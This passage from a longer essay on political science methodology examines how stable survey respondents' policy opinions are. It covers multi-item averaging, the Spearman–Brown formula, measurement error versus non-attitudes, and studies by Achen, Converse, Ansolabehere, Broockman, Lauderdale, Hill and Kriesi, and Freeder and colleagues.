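|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Averaging three questions gives more than half of the total improvement, and averaging ten gives about nine tenths of it. A survey with only four or five questions on the economy would still measure economic opinions far better than one with a single question.

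### Checks with other panels

Freeder and colleagues found the same rise in an American panel that ran from 1972 to 1976. They had only four economic items, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and aid to minorities. The average over-time correlation was 0.43 for one item, 0.50 for two, 0.56 for three and 0.61 for all four. Entering the first and last figures in the formula gives a true correlation of about 0.71 over four years. The model then predicts 0.54 for two items and 0.58 for three, slightly above the observed figures, so the correlation rose a little more gradually than the model predicts. They found similar increases in British panels. In their own ten-item panel from 2015 and 2016, the correlation rose by about 0.2, and the last five items accounted for only a quarter of the increase.

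However, a rising curve is weak evidence for the whole model, because questions that have anything lasting in common will usually produce one. Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging reduces random noise whatever its source. Random answers from people with no opinion cancel out just as errors from misheard words do.

A later study, *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which latent variables lie behind which items and then estimate how strongly each item depends on them. Using panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, it found stable preferences in many policy areas. LSE's summary of the results, *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters* (2016), reports stability as loadings, which here measure how closely each wave reflects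 a person's underlying preference. In the 2010s panel, the loading was 0.897 for issue preferences overall and 0.958 for party identification. If two waves each correlate at 0.9 with the same underlying preference and share nothing else, they correlate with each other at about 0.8, roughly the correlation the economic scale reached.

Some single subjects had higher loadings. Those for gay marriage in the 2010s ranged from 0.894 to 0.967, nearly the same as for party. "About half" is an average over questions, and some opinions are steadier, or easier to ask about, than others.

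### Agreement within one interview

In a split-half test, the researcher divides the questions on one subject into two sets, makes a scale from each, and correlates the two scores. Both scores come from the same interview, so opinions have no time to change between the two measurements, and no second wave is needed. If the items all measure the same true attitude, the correlation between two scales of K items each should equal the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for K items.

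Political scientists usually treat such a correlation as evidence about "constraint", Converse's word for how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. Low correlations between single questions had persuaded many of them that most citizens' opinions had little structure. Ansolabehere tested this by combining economic questions from the 1996 survey into scales of up to 17 items each. The correlation between the two scales became much higher as they got longer. The formula shows why this can happen. If two questions correlate at only 0.2, two scales of 17 such questions should correlate at 17 × 0.2 / (1 + 16 × 0.2), or 0.81.

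According to Ansolabehere, people with little education showed as much constraint, meaning how well their opinions fitted together, on averaged scales as highly educated people showed on single items. Judging the less educated group by single questions would therefore have greatly underestimated its constraint.

A scale might look stable because it includes questions about general values, such as whether government does too much. People may hold firm general values without having an opinion on any actual policy. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with only specific policy questions and still found that averaging made opinions look much more stable. The four items in the 1972–76 panel that Freeder and colleagues studied are also specific proposals, and averaging them raised the correlation by 0.18. The gain in stability therefore doesn't depend on including questions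 about general values. People may still lack a fixed opinion on each proposal, since the scale could be recording a general lean that the four proposals have in common. Ansolabehere and colleagues also compared respondents who knew a lot about politics with those who knew little, which is relevant to whether the noise comes from the question or the respondent.

### Predicting the vote

Votes provide an outside check on whether averaging makes survey answers more useful as well as steadier. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that issue scales predicted presidential votes much better than single questions did, and that the scales' influence approached that of party identification.

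Ansolabehere's slides give figures for the 1992 and 1996 elections. The models predict a person's vote from party identification, self-described ideology, and opinions on economic and moral issues. Each coefficient shows how strongly the vote depends on one of these when the others stay the same.

| | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic questions entered singly, average size of coefficient | 0.09 | 0.07 |
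| Economic scale | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Moral questions entered singly, average size of coefficient | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Moral scale | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Party identification, with single questions | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Party identification, with scales | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In 1992 the coefficient for the economic scale was about four times its standard error, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. Only 9 per cent of the single economic questions had a statistically significant coefficient, when about 5 per cent would by chance, so a researcher who tried them one by one could easily have concluded that economic opinions hardly mattered.

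Part of this contrast arises because similar questions entered into a model together divide a shared effect among themselves, so each coefficient is small even if the questions contain little error. The models with single questions also fitted the votes better than the models with scales. Their pseudo-R² (higher means a better fit) was 0.695 against 0.622 in 1992 and 0.672 against 0.629 in 1996. This is to be expected, because a separate coefficient for each question gives a model more freedom to match the sample. But a scale replaces dozens of unreliable numbers with one, which gives a much clearer estimate of how much a whole area of policy matters.

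The fall in the coefficient for party is just as informative, because when one of two correlated predictors is measured more accurately, it absorbs some of the other's effect. Suppose that party and issue opinions each have a variance of 1 and a true effect of 1 on the vote, and that they correlate at 0.5. If party is measured without error and issue opinions with a reliability of 0.5, a regression gives coefficients of 1.29 for party and 0.61 for issues, per standard deviation of each measure. With the average of ten such issue items, the coefficients are 1.06 and 0.93. Party may therefore have appeared dominant in earlier studies partly because it was measured better than opinions were.

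The link to the vote shows that the scales contain information that matters outside the interview. It doesn't show that opinions cause votes, because some people choose a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's policies.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula for the true correlation depends on the assumptions that all the items in an issue area measure the same attitude and that errors on different items are independent.

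If the first assumption held exactly, answers to two different economic questions in the same interview should correlate more strongly than answers to one question asked two years apart, because opinions have no time to change within an interview. With the estimates above, the two correlations would be 0.52 and 0.41. In real surveys, answers to different economic questions often correlate less strongly than this predicts. A person may favour government health insurance and oppose higher taxes on the rich for years. A model with a single attitude counts these separate, real opinions as error, and this part of the error is the same in both waves.

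Errors that belong to one item can last in the same way. Someone who always misunderstands a particular phrase will probably misunderstand it again two years later. Ansolabehere and colleagues consider errors that persist between waves in a footnote, and the effect is easy to work out. Let c be the correlation between a person's errors on the same item in the two waves, with errors on different items still independent. The over-time correlation becomes

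(s + c × q/K) / (1 + q/K)

Suppose the true stability, s, is 0.79, half the variance in each item is error (so q is 1), and c is 0.3. The correlation for a single item is then 0.55, compared with 0.40 if c were 0, because the lasting part of the error makes answers look steadier. For 23 items it is 0.77 instead of 0.76. Entering 0.55 and 0.77 in the formula gives an estimated true correlation of 0.78, but an error share of only about 30 per cent instead of 50. Lasting item-specific errors therefore barely affect the estimate of stability but make the estimate of error too low. If c were as high as s, averaging would not raise the correlation at all. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.76 in the economic scale, so most of what averaging removed can't have lasted for two years.

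The second assumption fails if something affects many answers at once. A man who lost his job the week before might give more generous answers than usual to every question about welfare and unemployment. If a tenth of the error variance is shared, averaging 23 items leaves an error variance of 0.1 + 0.9/23, or 0.14, instead of 0.04. When the shared error is different in the next wave, the correlation between the two scale scores is about 0.69 instead of 0.76, and adding questions cannot raise it above 0.72. The scale would then make opinions look less stable than they are.

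Shared errors that also persist, such as a response bias on items all worded in the same direction, have the opposite effect. Averaging does not reduce them, and the formula includes them in the attitude, as the three-wave models do.

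## What a multi-item average measures

A person can keep the same average over many policies without having a steady opinion on any of them. Suppose a woman answers twenty yes-or-no questions about policy and has a 70 per cent chance of giving the liberal answer to each. She will give about 14 liberal answers in every interview, but often to different questions. The chance that she gives the same answer to a question twice is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Another woman has made up her mind about all twenty policies and gives the same 14 liberal answers every time. Averaging the twenty answers gives both women about the same score in every interview.

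### Three parts of an answer

A model with a single attitude behind all the items can't tell these women apart. A slightly longer equation can:

answer = shared leaning + lasting view specific to that item + momentary variation

The shared leaning is whatever pushes a person's answers to different questions in the same direction, such as a general liking for government spending. The specific part is a lasting departure from that leaning on one policy. For example, a man who favours most government programmes may have opposed government health insurance for twenty years. Momentary variation is random error plus any real mood that has passed by the next interview.

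The extra term changes what "true attitude" means. Achen's model compares answers to the same question in several waves, so its true attitude combines the leaning and the specific view. Averaging answers to many different questions tends to cancel people's specific views along with their errors, leaving mostly the leaning. Achen's estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 are close to the 0.79 for the economic scale, but they include the stability of specific views, which the scale mostly averages out.

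Two correlations are enough to measure the three parts if the parts are unrelated to one another and the lasting ones don't change between waves. The correlation between answers to two different questions in one interview is the leaning's share of the variance, because the leaning is all they have in common. Two answers to the same question in different waves also have the specific view in common, so their correlation is the sum of the leaning's and the specific view's shares.

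Published figures for the economic questions in the 1990–92 panel put the average correlation between different questions in one wave at about 0.19, and between answers to the same question two years apart at about 0.41. Therefore:

shared leaning = 0.19

lasting view specific to the item = 0.41 − 0.19 = 0.22

momentary variation = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59

This split is my own rough calculation, not a published estimate. The two averages come from slightly different sets of questions, and any real change of opinion over the two years counts as momentary variation.

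The 23-item scale gives a rough estimate of how much people's views changed between 1990 and 1992. If nobody's general leaning or specific views had changed, the scale's correlation over time should have been (0.19 + 0.22/23) / (0.19 + 0.81/23), or 0.89. It was 0.76, which the model produces if people's leanings in the two years correlated at about 0.84. If their specific views changed at the same rate, leanings and specific views together made up 0.41/0.84, or 0.49, of the variance in an answer at any one time. Leanings account for 0.19 of that and specific views for 0.30, and the remaining 0.51 is momentary variation. So about half the variance in a typical answer is momentary, as Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated, but more than half of the rest comes from views on the specific policy rather than from the general leaning.

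Under the simpler split, the leaning accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in one answer and about 84 per cent in the 23-item scale. The share due to the specific views falls from 22 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The 23-item scale would be about as stable if nobody had views on particular policies. If leanings accounted for 0.19 of the variation in each answer and the rest were purely momentary, scale scores would still correlate at 0.84 across waves, as long as leanings stayed the same. Answers to single questions would correlate at only 0.19. The evidence that people do hold such views is therefore the observed correlation of 0.41 for single questions, which is also the figure that made their opinions look weak.

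### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimated the three parts directly. It reanalysed the survey behind Broockman's *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016). The survey interviewed 1,137 Americans in early January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. Thirteen questions covered subjects from taxes and Medicare (government health insurance for older Americans) to abortion and immigration. Each offered a range of concrete policies, with the status quo in the middle, the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side, and more extreme policies beyond those. Spelling out the options makes it less likely that two people with the same view will pick different points on the scale.

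In their model, a respondent's position on an issue is

position = β × θ + ν + ε

Here θ is the person's place on a single left–right dimension, β is how strongly the issue depends on that dimension, ν is the person's lasting deviation on the issue, and ε is whatever differs between the waves. The respondent picks the option whose range contains their position. Since θ has a variance of 1, ideology contributes β² to the variance of positions. If β is 0.6 and the other two terms each have a variance of 1, ideology accounts for 0.36/2.36, or 15 per cent, of the variance.

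Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variance, lasting idiosyncratic views for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent, each with a margin of error of three or four points. The subtraction used above gives almost the same result. In the dissertation that contains an earlier version of his article, Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, reports that answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 between the waves and answers on different issues at 0.13. (These are estimated correlations between the positions behind the answers.)

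| | Shared leaning | Lasting view on the item | Momentary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic questions, 1990–92, by subtraction | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Many issues, 2014, by subtraction | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Many issues, 2014, Lauderdale and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The 2014 questions probably show more lasting specific opinion because the waves were only about six weeks apart, the options were concrete, and the estimates are of underlying positions, which are steadier than the coarse answers people give. The leaning is weaker because the questions cover both economic and moral issues, and people who agree about taxes often disagree about abortion.

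People's opinions on an issue can be stable without being ideological. Views on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care depended most on the left–right dimension, but views on immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care were the most stable. Respondents had firm opinions on marijuana, but their other answers barely predicted them. The case for non-attitudes is strongest for trade unions, where answers were neither ideological nor stable.

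Some of the idiosyncratic share comes from allowing only one ideological dimension. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second, the share attributed to ideology rose ten points to 24 per cent and instability did not change, so the increase came from views the simpler model had counted as idiosyncratic. When they merged all the options on each side of the status quo, ideology rose to 20 per cent and instability fell, because people were steadier about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far.

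They also applied a one-wave version of the model to state legislators and found that ideology explained 55 per cent of the variance in their positions, against 15 per cent for citizens on the same issues. One interview per person can't show how much of the remaining variance was lasting opinion in either group, but the contrast shows that the method can detect strong ideology where it exists.

In this model, "idiosyncrasy" means anything lasting and specific to one issue. That includes persistent misreadings and remembered answers, which would make the 42 per cent too high. The figure could also be too low, because some of the instability may be real change, although Lauderdale and colleagues think real change matters more over periods longer than six weeks. They also expect less prominent issues to show more instability. They note that people who returned for the second wave knew slightly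 more about politics than those who dropped out, which may have made the sample look steadier than the public.

### Separating the issue from the question format

The response format can also make a person's answers to different questions resemble one another. Someone who avoids the ends of every seven-point scale will give similar answers on welfare and defence for reasons unrelated to either issue. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* accounts for this with a multi-trait multi-method model, which treats each answer as a combination of a preference in an issue area, an effect of the question format, and error.

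To separate the effect of a preference from the effect of question format, a researcher needs questions on one issue area in several formats and questions on several areas in one format. Suppose two questions on welfare correlate at 0.45 when they share a format and at 0.35 when they don't. If the effects simply add up, the format accounts for 0.10 of the first correlation and the preference for the other 0.35. Without this correction, a researcher could mistake a habit in how people use the scale for a leaning that the answers share.

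The study found stable preferences after making this correction. It also found that ideological structure increased from the 1970s to the 2010s, meaning that people's opinions on different questions fit together better. The three-part model shows how structure can grow while stability stays much the same. Suppose the leaning's share of the variance rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the share of specific views falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Answers to the same question still correlate at 0.40 across waves, but the correlation between answers to different questions doubles.

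A preference in an issue area is broader than an opinion on a policy. For example, someone with a stable preference on moral issues could be generally traditionalist but give shifting answers about each particular law. The study therefore supports stable preferences that are more specific than a single left–right leaning but broader than a settled view on every proposal.

### Extreme views that average to the middle

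An average can also misdescribe people who do have firm views. Broockman imagines a voter who would bar gay people from teaching in public schools and open the borders to unlimited immigration. Asked in a survey whether gay marriage should be illegal and whether government should restrict immigration, she says yes to the first, a conservative answer, and no to the second, a liberal one, so her average puts her in the centre. A legislator who prefers civil unions to gay marriage and wants some limits on low-skilled immigration gives the conservative answer both times. His average makes him an extreme conservative, although his policies are much milder than hers. In Broockman's view, such a score measures how consistently a person takes one side, not how extreme the person's policies are.

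He tested this by giving respondents 21 yes-or-no questions from earlier research and scoring their answers with item response theory, a standard method that uses people's patterns of answers to place them on a scale. He then counted how often the same people chose extreme policies on the questions with concrete options. People at both ends of the scale chose extreme policies no more often than people in the middle, which suggests that extreme scores didn't reflect extreme policy views. On the typical issue, about 45 per cent of the public chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position, and 18 per cent chose the moderate one.

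These percentages come from single answers, which momentary variation spreads towards both ends of the scale. If positions follow a bell curve and 56 per cent of their variance is lasting, as the correlation of 0.56 suggests, then about 31 per cent of people would have lasting extreme views, compared with the 45 per cent of answers that are extreme. The share in the middle would rise from 18 per cent to about 24. This calculation is rough because opinion on many issues leans to one side. Random answers could also hide a link between extreme scores and extreme policies. Four of the seven options are extreme, so someone who picks at random will choose an extreme one 57 per cent of the time but will tend to score in the middle of the scale. The survey therefore overstates how many people hold extreme views, but even after the adjustment most people are not centrists on the typical issue.

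Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, defend a more literal reading of middling scores. A real centrist also gives mixed answers. She opposes raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and opposes cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Their model sorts respondents into those whose answers fit a position on one left–right line, those with genuine views that don't fit it, and those who answer as if at random. They applied it to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. Fowler (2022), summarizing the work, reports that nearly three quarters fit the line and that most of these are moderates.

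That figure is compatible with the 14 per cent for ideology because the two measure different things. The figure counts the people whom the line describes better than the model's two alternatives, while the 14 per cent is a share of the variance in opinions. The line can be the best of the three descriptions for a man and still predict his view on abortion badly. Fowler and colleagues accept that people on the line also have idiosyncratic views on single issues.

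The non-ideological alternatives in their model are also too restrictive. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, point out that under the model, ideological respondents can take any position along the line, but everyone with non-ideological views has the same chance of saying yes to a given question. The model can therefore describe a group of libertarians or a group with the opposite opinions, but not both at once. Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another and mixed them with 10,000 whose views were partly or wholly ideological. The model classified three quarters of the 5,000 as ideological, disproportionately as moderates.

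Broockman and Lauderdale were defending their own earlier findings, and a simulation can't show how many real respondents the model misplaces. But their objection to the data is hard to answer. Fowler and colleagues used one interview per person. When an otherwise conservative respondent gives a liberal answer on abortion, a single interview can't show whether the answer is a slip or a conviction, but asking again can.

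### Leanings, policies and representation

What an average measures depends on what its items have in common. Under the simpler split for 1990–92, a score on the 23-item economic scale correlates at about 0.92 with a person's leaning, but at only about 0.66 with the person's lasting view on any one of the 23 policies. A single answer about that policy correlates with the lasting view almost as strongly, at 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). So the 23-item score measures someone's view of government health insurance, for example, only slightly better than one question about it does.

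To measure an opinion on one policy, a researcher has to repeat the question or ask several differently worded questions about that policy. Asking the same question five times would raise the correlation from 0.64 to about 0.88 if the errors were independent.

Stable scales are good evidence that voters have lasting general outlooks. The scales also predict votes, which suggests that those outlooks matter when people choose between parties. A researcher who claims that voters know what they want on a particular law needs evidence that their answers about that law persist. The 2014 survey provides some evidence of this for immigration and marijuana, and much less for trade unions.

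Specific views also seem to influence political choices. Broockman found that opinions at odds with a person's general ideology, which a scale would treat as errors, could strongly predict the person's later choices. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a study of British panel data, argues that citizens form meaningful opinions on different sets of issues and often combine them in ways that ideology doesn't predict. This resembles Converse's picture of a separate public for each issue, but with much more genuine opinion. The book also finds that ideology and the lack of opinions both explain important aspects of public opinion.

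The choice of measure can reverse the answer to whether a politician represents voters. Broockman gives the example of a district with five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, in different combinations, so three of the five voters are liberal on every issue. A legislator who votes the liberal way all five times agrees with the majority every time. But on a scale from 0 (always conservative) to 1 (always liberal), each voter scores 0.6 and the legislator scores 1, so the legislator looks more extreme than every voter in the district. To match the voters' score, the legislator would have to vote against the majority on two issues, and any two would do.

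## Is the noise in the question or in the respondent?

About half the variance in a typical answer does not last until the next interview. Achen attributes this to vague questions, which distort everybody's answer to a similar degree. Converse attributes it mostly to people who have no opinion to report. The total amount of noise can't show who is right, because a sample's error variance is the mean of its members' individual error variances, as Erikson explained in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*. Achen and Converse disagree about how much those individual variances differ.

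### Random answers and the rising curve

When researchers average more items, the correlation between waves rises. Ansolabehere and colleagues took this as evidence of real opinions, arguing that the correlations would have stayed low if many people had answered at random. But they would not have stayed low, as the derivation below shows. The derivation is my own, but it needs only the rules for variances that led to the Spearman–Brown formula.

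Let s now be the share of people who hold one fixed attitude and give the matching answer to every item in every wave. Everyone else answers every item at random. Suppose answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Any two answers from the same person, either to different items or in different waves, have a covariance of 1 among people with an attitude, because the answers are identical, and 0 among everyone else. Their covariance in the whole population is therefore s.

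The average of K items has a variance made up of K variances of 1 and K × (K − 1) covariances of s, all divided by K²:

variance of the average = (1 + (K − 1) × s) / K

Every item in one wave has a covariance of s with every item in the other, so the two averages also have a covariance of s. Dividing this by the variance gives

correlation between waves = K × s / (1 + (K − 1) × s)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula with s, the share of people who have an attitude, in place of item reliability. If s is 0.4, a single item correlates at 0.4 between waves and a ten-item scale at 4/4.6, or 0.87, even though 60 per cent of people have no attitude.

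The correlation rises because averaging moves the random answerers towards the middle of the scale. Their ten-item averages have a variance of 0.1, while the averages of people who hold an attitude still have a variance of 1. A correlation depends mostly on people far from the middle, so the 60 per cent who answer at random hardly affect it. Within that group, scores still correlate at 0 between waves, however long the scale is.

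A mixture can also reproduce the published figures for the economic scale. Suppose 52 per cent of people have an economic attitude, these attitudes correlate at 0.79 over two years, and the other 48 per cent of people answer at random. A single item then correlates at 0.41 and a 23-item scale at 0.76, as in the 1990–92 panel. The "48 per cent error" could therefore mean either that nearly half the variance in everyone's answers is error or that nearly half the people answer at random.

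Freeder and colleagues list three kinds of noise that averaging reduces: measurement error, randomness in which of a person's conflicting ideas come to mind, and extra noise among people who don't know where the parties stand.

### Comparing informed and uninformed people

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare well-informed respondents with the rest, a comparison Erikson called "the key issue of the controversy". If the question causes the noise, well-informed people's answers should be about as unstable as everyone else's. If the noise comes from people without opinions, it should be greatest among those who pay least attention to politics.

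Achen estimated how much error each person's answers contained and used regression to see which kinds of people had more. He found only slight differences. His estimates for individuals were very imprecise, because each person had answered a question only three times. If errors follow a bell curve, an error variance estimated from three answers is typically off by as much as the true variance. Achen acknowledged that this imprecision lowers the correlations in his regression and makes them look less significant. But he argued that they were too low for even a large correction to matter, and that the imprecision doesn't bias the regression coefficients, which were also small.

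Erikson also found little difference by political sophistication. The error variances he estimated for the eight policy items were, if anything, slightly higher among the more sophisticated. He also tested whether people who contradict themselves are guessing. If they are, their answers on one issue shouldn't predict their answers on another. He took the five pairs of issues on which consistent respondents' answers were most closely related, and looked at people who had contradicted themselves on both issues in a pair. In all five pairs their answers were still related in the expected direction, with an average association of 0.32 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 a perfect one. Each comparison included only 30 to 60 people, but the result is hard to explain if all of them were guessing.

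Ansolabehere and colleagues found an average difference of about 0.15 in over-time correlations between people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little. The difference is modest, but in a mixed population scales can hide a much larger one. Suppose that 70 per cent of well-informed people and 50 per cent of poorly informed people have real opinions. By the formula above, the two groups' correlations differ by 0.20 on a single item, 0.10 on a four-item scale and only 0.02 on a 25-item scale. The comparison works well only if the researcher can accurately separate people with opinions from those without.

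General sophistication may be a poor guide to which respondents have stable opinions on a given issue. Erikson pointed out that a person's stability on an issue might depend on interest in that issue, which might be unrelated to general sophistication. Converse had found that people whose answers were stable on one issue were not much more likely than others to be stable on another. Achen cited W. Lance Bennett's argument that uninformed citizens may develop stable opinions because they lack information and so respond to the symbols that political leaders use. If Bennett is right, equal stability among sophisticated and unsophisticated respondents doesn't show that their opinions are equally thought out.

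The difference is much larger between the public and politicians or other elites. Converse's evidence on this was weak, partly because the congressmen had answered differently worded questions. Freeder and colleagues cite studies from 1986 and 1992 in which elites gave much more stable answers than the public to identical questions. If vague questions caused the instability, they should affect both groups. But elites may hold more widely differing views, which raises the correlation between repeated answers even when the error is the same. For example, if the error variance is 1 for everyone, and true attitudes have a variance of 1 among citizens and 3 among politicians, reliability is 0.50 for citizens and 0.75 for politicians.

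### Three kinds of respondent in Switzerland

Another approach infers the groups from the pattern of answers, without using any measure of knowledge. Hill and Kriesi's *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001) extended Converse's black-and-white model, in which people either hold a fixed opinion or answer at random. They used a Swiss panel that asked about six policies to reduce pollution from cars. The panel had four waves between December 1993 and autumn 1995, and 669 people answered all four.

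The model divides respondents into three groups. Opinion holders stay on one side of an issue, though they may move between mild and strong agreement. Vacillating changers answer independently in each wave, with fixed chances of agreeing, disagreeing or having no opinion. Durable changers switch exactly once and keep their new opinion. Someone who crosses sides twice must be a vacillating changer. Someone who never crosses is probably an opinion holder but could be a vacillating changer whose answers stayed on one side by chance, so the model gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.

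| Policy | Opinion holders | Vacillating changers | Durable changers | Vacillators' chance of agreeing / disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53% | 39% | 8% | 52% / 45% |
| Carbon dioxide tax | 40% | 53% | 7% | 57% / 37% |
| Large rise in petrol price | 44% | 48% | 8% | 48% / 45% |
| Promotion of electric vehicles | 39% | 57% | 4% | 70% / 24% |
| Car-free zones | 58% | 40% | 2% | 67% / 31% |
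| Parking restrictions | 37% | 58% | 5% | 63% / 33% |

Respondents who vacillate are fairly unlikely to stay on one side by chance over four waves. On the carbon dioxide tax, their chance of doing so is 12 per cent, compared with 46 per cent over two waves.

The vacillating group is much smaller than the 80 per cent that Converse had estimated with his own model. Hill and Kriesi also tested whether vacillators were equally likely to agree and disagree, as Converse's idea of a non-attitude implies, and rejected this for every policy except the rise in petrol prices. They concluded that many vacillators did have ideas about the policy but were torn between them.

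Hill and Kriesi also argued directly against measurement error. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of each person's answers averaged 0.35 to 0.41 for opinion holders and 0.88 to 1.09 for vacillating changers. They thought it implausible that measurement error could differ so much between people. But this comparison is partly circular, because the model defines opinion holders as people who don't switch sides, and the answers of such people are bound to vary less.

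People can also appear to fall into distinct groups when everyone's answers are equally prone to error. Suppose that everybody has an opinion, that opinions and errors both follow bell curves with the same variance, and that people answer yes or no in four waves of a survey. The number of times a person says yes is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so 40 per cent of people give the same answer every time. A researcher who assumed a mix of fixed believers and coin-tossers would conclude that 31 per cent were believers and 69 per cent had no opinion.

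With four waves, however, the researcher could detect the mistake. In a sample of 669, the researcher's model would predict that about 172 people said yes exactly twice, but only about 134 would have done so. Hill and Kriesi tested their model only against simpler versions of it, so their tests don't show whether a model with equal error for everyone would fit worse. Their model also had trouble reproducing the two or three most common patterns of answers. The Swiss study is good evidence against pure coin-tossing, but weaker evidence against Achen.

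### Knowing which party stands where

Freeder and colleagues argued that the earlier comparisons had used the wrong kind of knowledge. In their view, the knowledge that matters is which positions belong with which party, which Converse called knowing "what goes with what". Someone may be able to name the chief justice without knowing which party favours government health insurance.

They used panel surveys that asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. These were American National Election Studies panels from the 1970s and 1990s, an American panel from 1976, British Election Study panels from 1992 to 1997 and from 1997 to 2001, and their own American panel from December 2015 and March 2016. They counted a person as knowing the positions on an issue only if the person placed the Democratic (or, in Britain, the more left-wing) side to the left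 of its opponent in both waves. Placing both sides at the same point, or answering "don't know", counted as not knowing. Requiring the correct order in both waves screens out most guessers. Someone who placed both parties at random on a seven-point scale would pass in one wave 43 per cent of the time and in both waves 18 per cent.

They then grouped people by how many of the four issues in an economic scale each person had placed correctly, and calculated the correlation of scale scores over time within each group.

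| Issues placed correctly | Correlation, US panel 1972–76 | Average correlation, six comparisons | Share of respondents, US panel 1972–76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 8% |

The average correlation is 0.48 higher in the top group than in the bottom group. By comparison, it is 0.18 higher with four items than with one, and about 0.3 higher in the most knowledgeable fifth on a general political quiz than in the least knowledgeable fifth. Three of the six comparisons use the same British panel over different periods, so the six aren't independent, but the pattern is the same in each. In their own ten-item panel, where the interviews were less than four months apart, answers were more stable in every group and the gap between the top and bottom groups was 0.31.

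People who know the parties' positions may also differ from others in age, education, how carefully they answer surveys, or other ways. To rule out such explanations, Freeder and colleagues compared the same respondents' answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions and issues where they didn't. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it. A person's age or general attentiveness can't explain this difference, because neither changes from issue to issue.

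The effect doubled, to about 24 points, when they counted only people who knew the parties' positions and agreed with their own party in the first wave. People who knew the positions but disagreed with their party gave very unstable answers on most issues, except marijuana, abortion, women's rights and busing to desegregate schools. Freeder and colleagues use this result to rule out the idea that knowing about an issue simply helps people answer questions about it more accurately, since that knowledge should also help people who disagree with their party.

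I don't think the result rules this out, because random error alone produces the same pattern. Suppose that four fifths of a party's supporters really agree with it on an issue, and that everyone's answer matches their real view 80 per cent of the time. Of those who express agreement in the first wave, 76 per cent will do so again in the second, but only 50 per cent of those who express disagreement will repeat it, because half of them really agree with the party and answered wrongly the first time. The disagreers seem to answer at random, although their answers are as reliable as everyone else's. The same effect can't explain the original 12-point difference, which doesn't depend on whether people agree with their party.

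### How many people hold stable views

The estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views comes from two steps. Freeder and colleagues first counted people in the knowledge groups whose scale scores correlated at 0.70 or above, which gave 25 to 50 per cent in the United States, depending on the panel. They then reduced the range to 20 to 40 per cent because only 70 to 80 per cent of people who know the parties' positions on an issue also agree with their own party. In Britain, the first step alone gave about 60 per cent in the mid-1990s and 40 per cent by the end of the decade, when the parties had moved closer together.

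The second step has the same problem with the disagreers, so I would put more weight on the range of 25 to 50 per cent. That range still depends on the cut-off of 0.70. A group below the cut-off can include many people with firm views, and a group above it can include some people without them.

The estimate also depends on how surveys measure knowledge. In a follow-up experiment, one of the three co-authors tested a different question format (Turney 2021, *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*) and found that the usual American format probably understates what less educated people know about the parties' positions. Turney also found that this knowledge has spread a good deal since the 1970s, probably because the parties have moved further apart. Both findings suggest that a survey today would find more people with stable views than the older panels did.

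### Noise or change

Freeder and colleagues had party placements for only a few items, so they also examined the 25-item economic scale that Ansolabehere and colleagues had built from the 1992–96 panel. They divided people into fifths by general political knowledge. I calculated the last two columns below with the formula that Ansolabehere and colleagues used to remove random error.

| Political knowledge | One item | Ten items | 25 items | Corrected correlation | Implied error in one item |
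|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 60% |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 58% |
| Middle | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Fourth | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Highest fifth | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 45% |

The share of error in a single answer falls only from 60 per cent among the least knowledgeable people to 45 per cent among the most knowledgeable, which fits Achen's and Erikson's finding that error differs little between groups. The corrected correlation differs much more, rising from 0.55 to 0.89. The least knowledgeable people's answers are somewhat consistent within an interview, so these people aren't answering purely at random. But the leaning behind their answers is considerably less likely to last four years than it is among the most knowledgeable.

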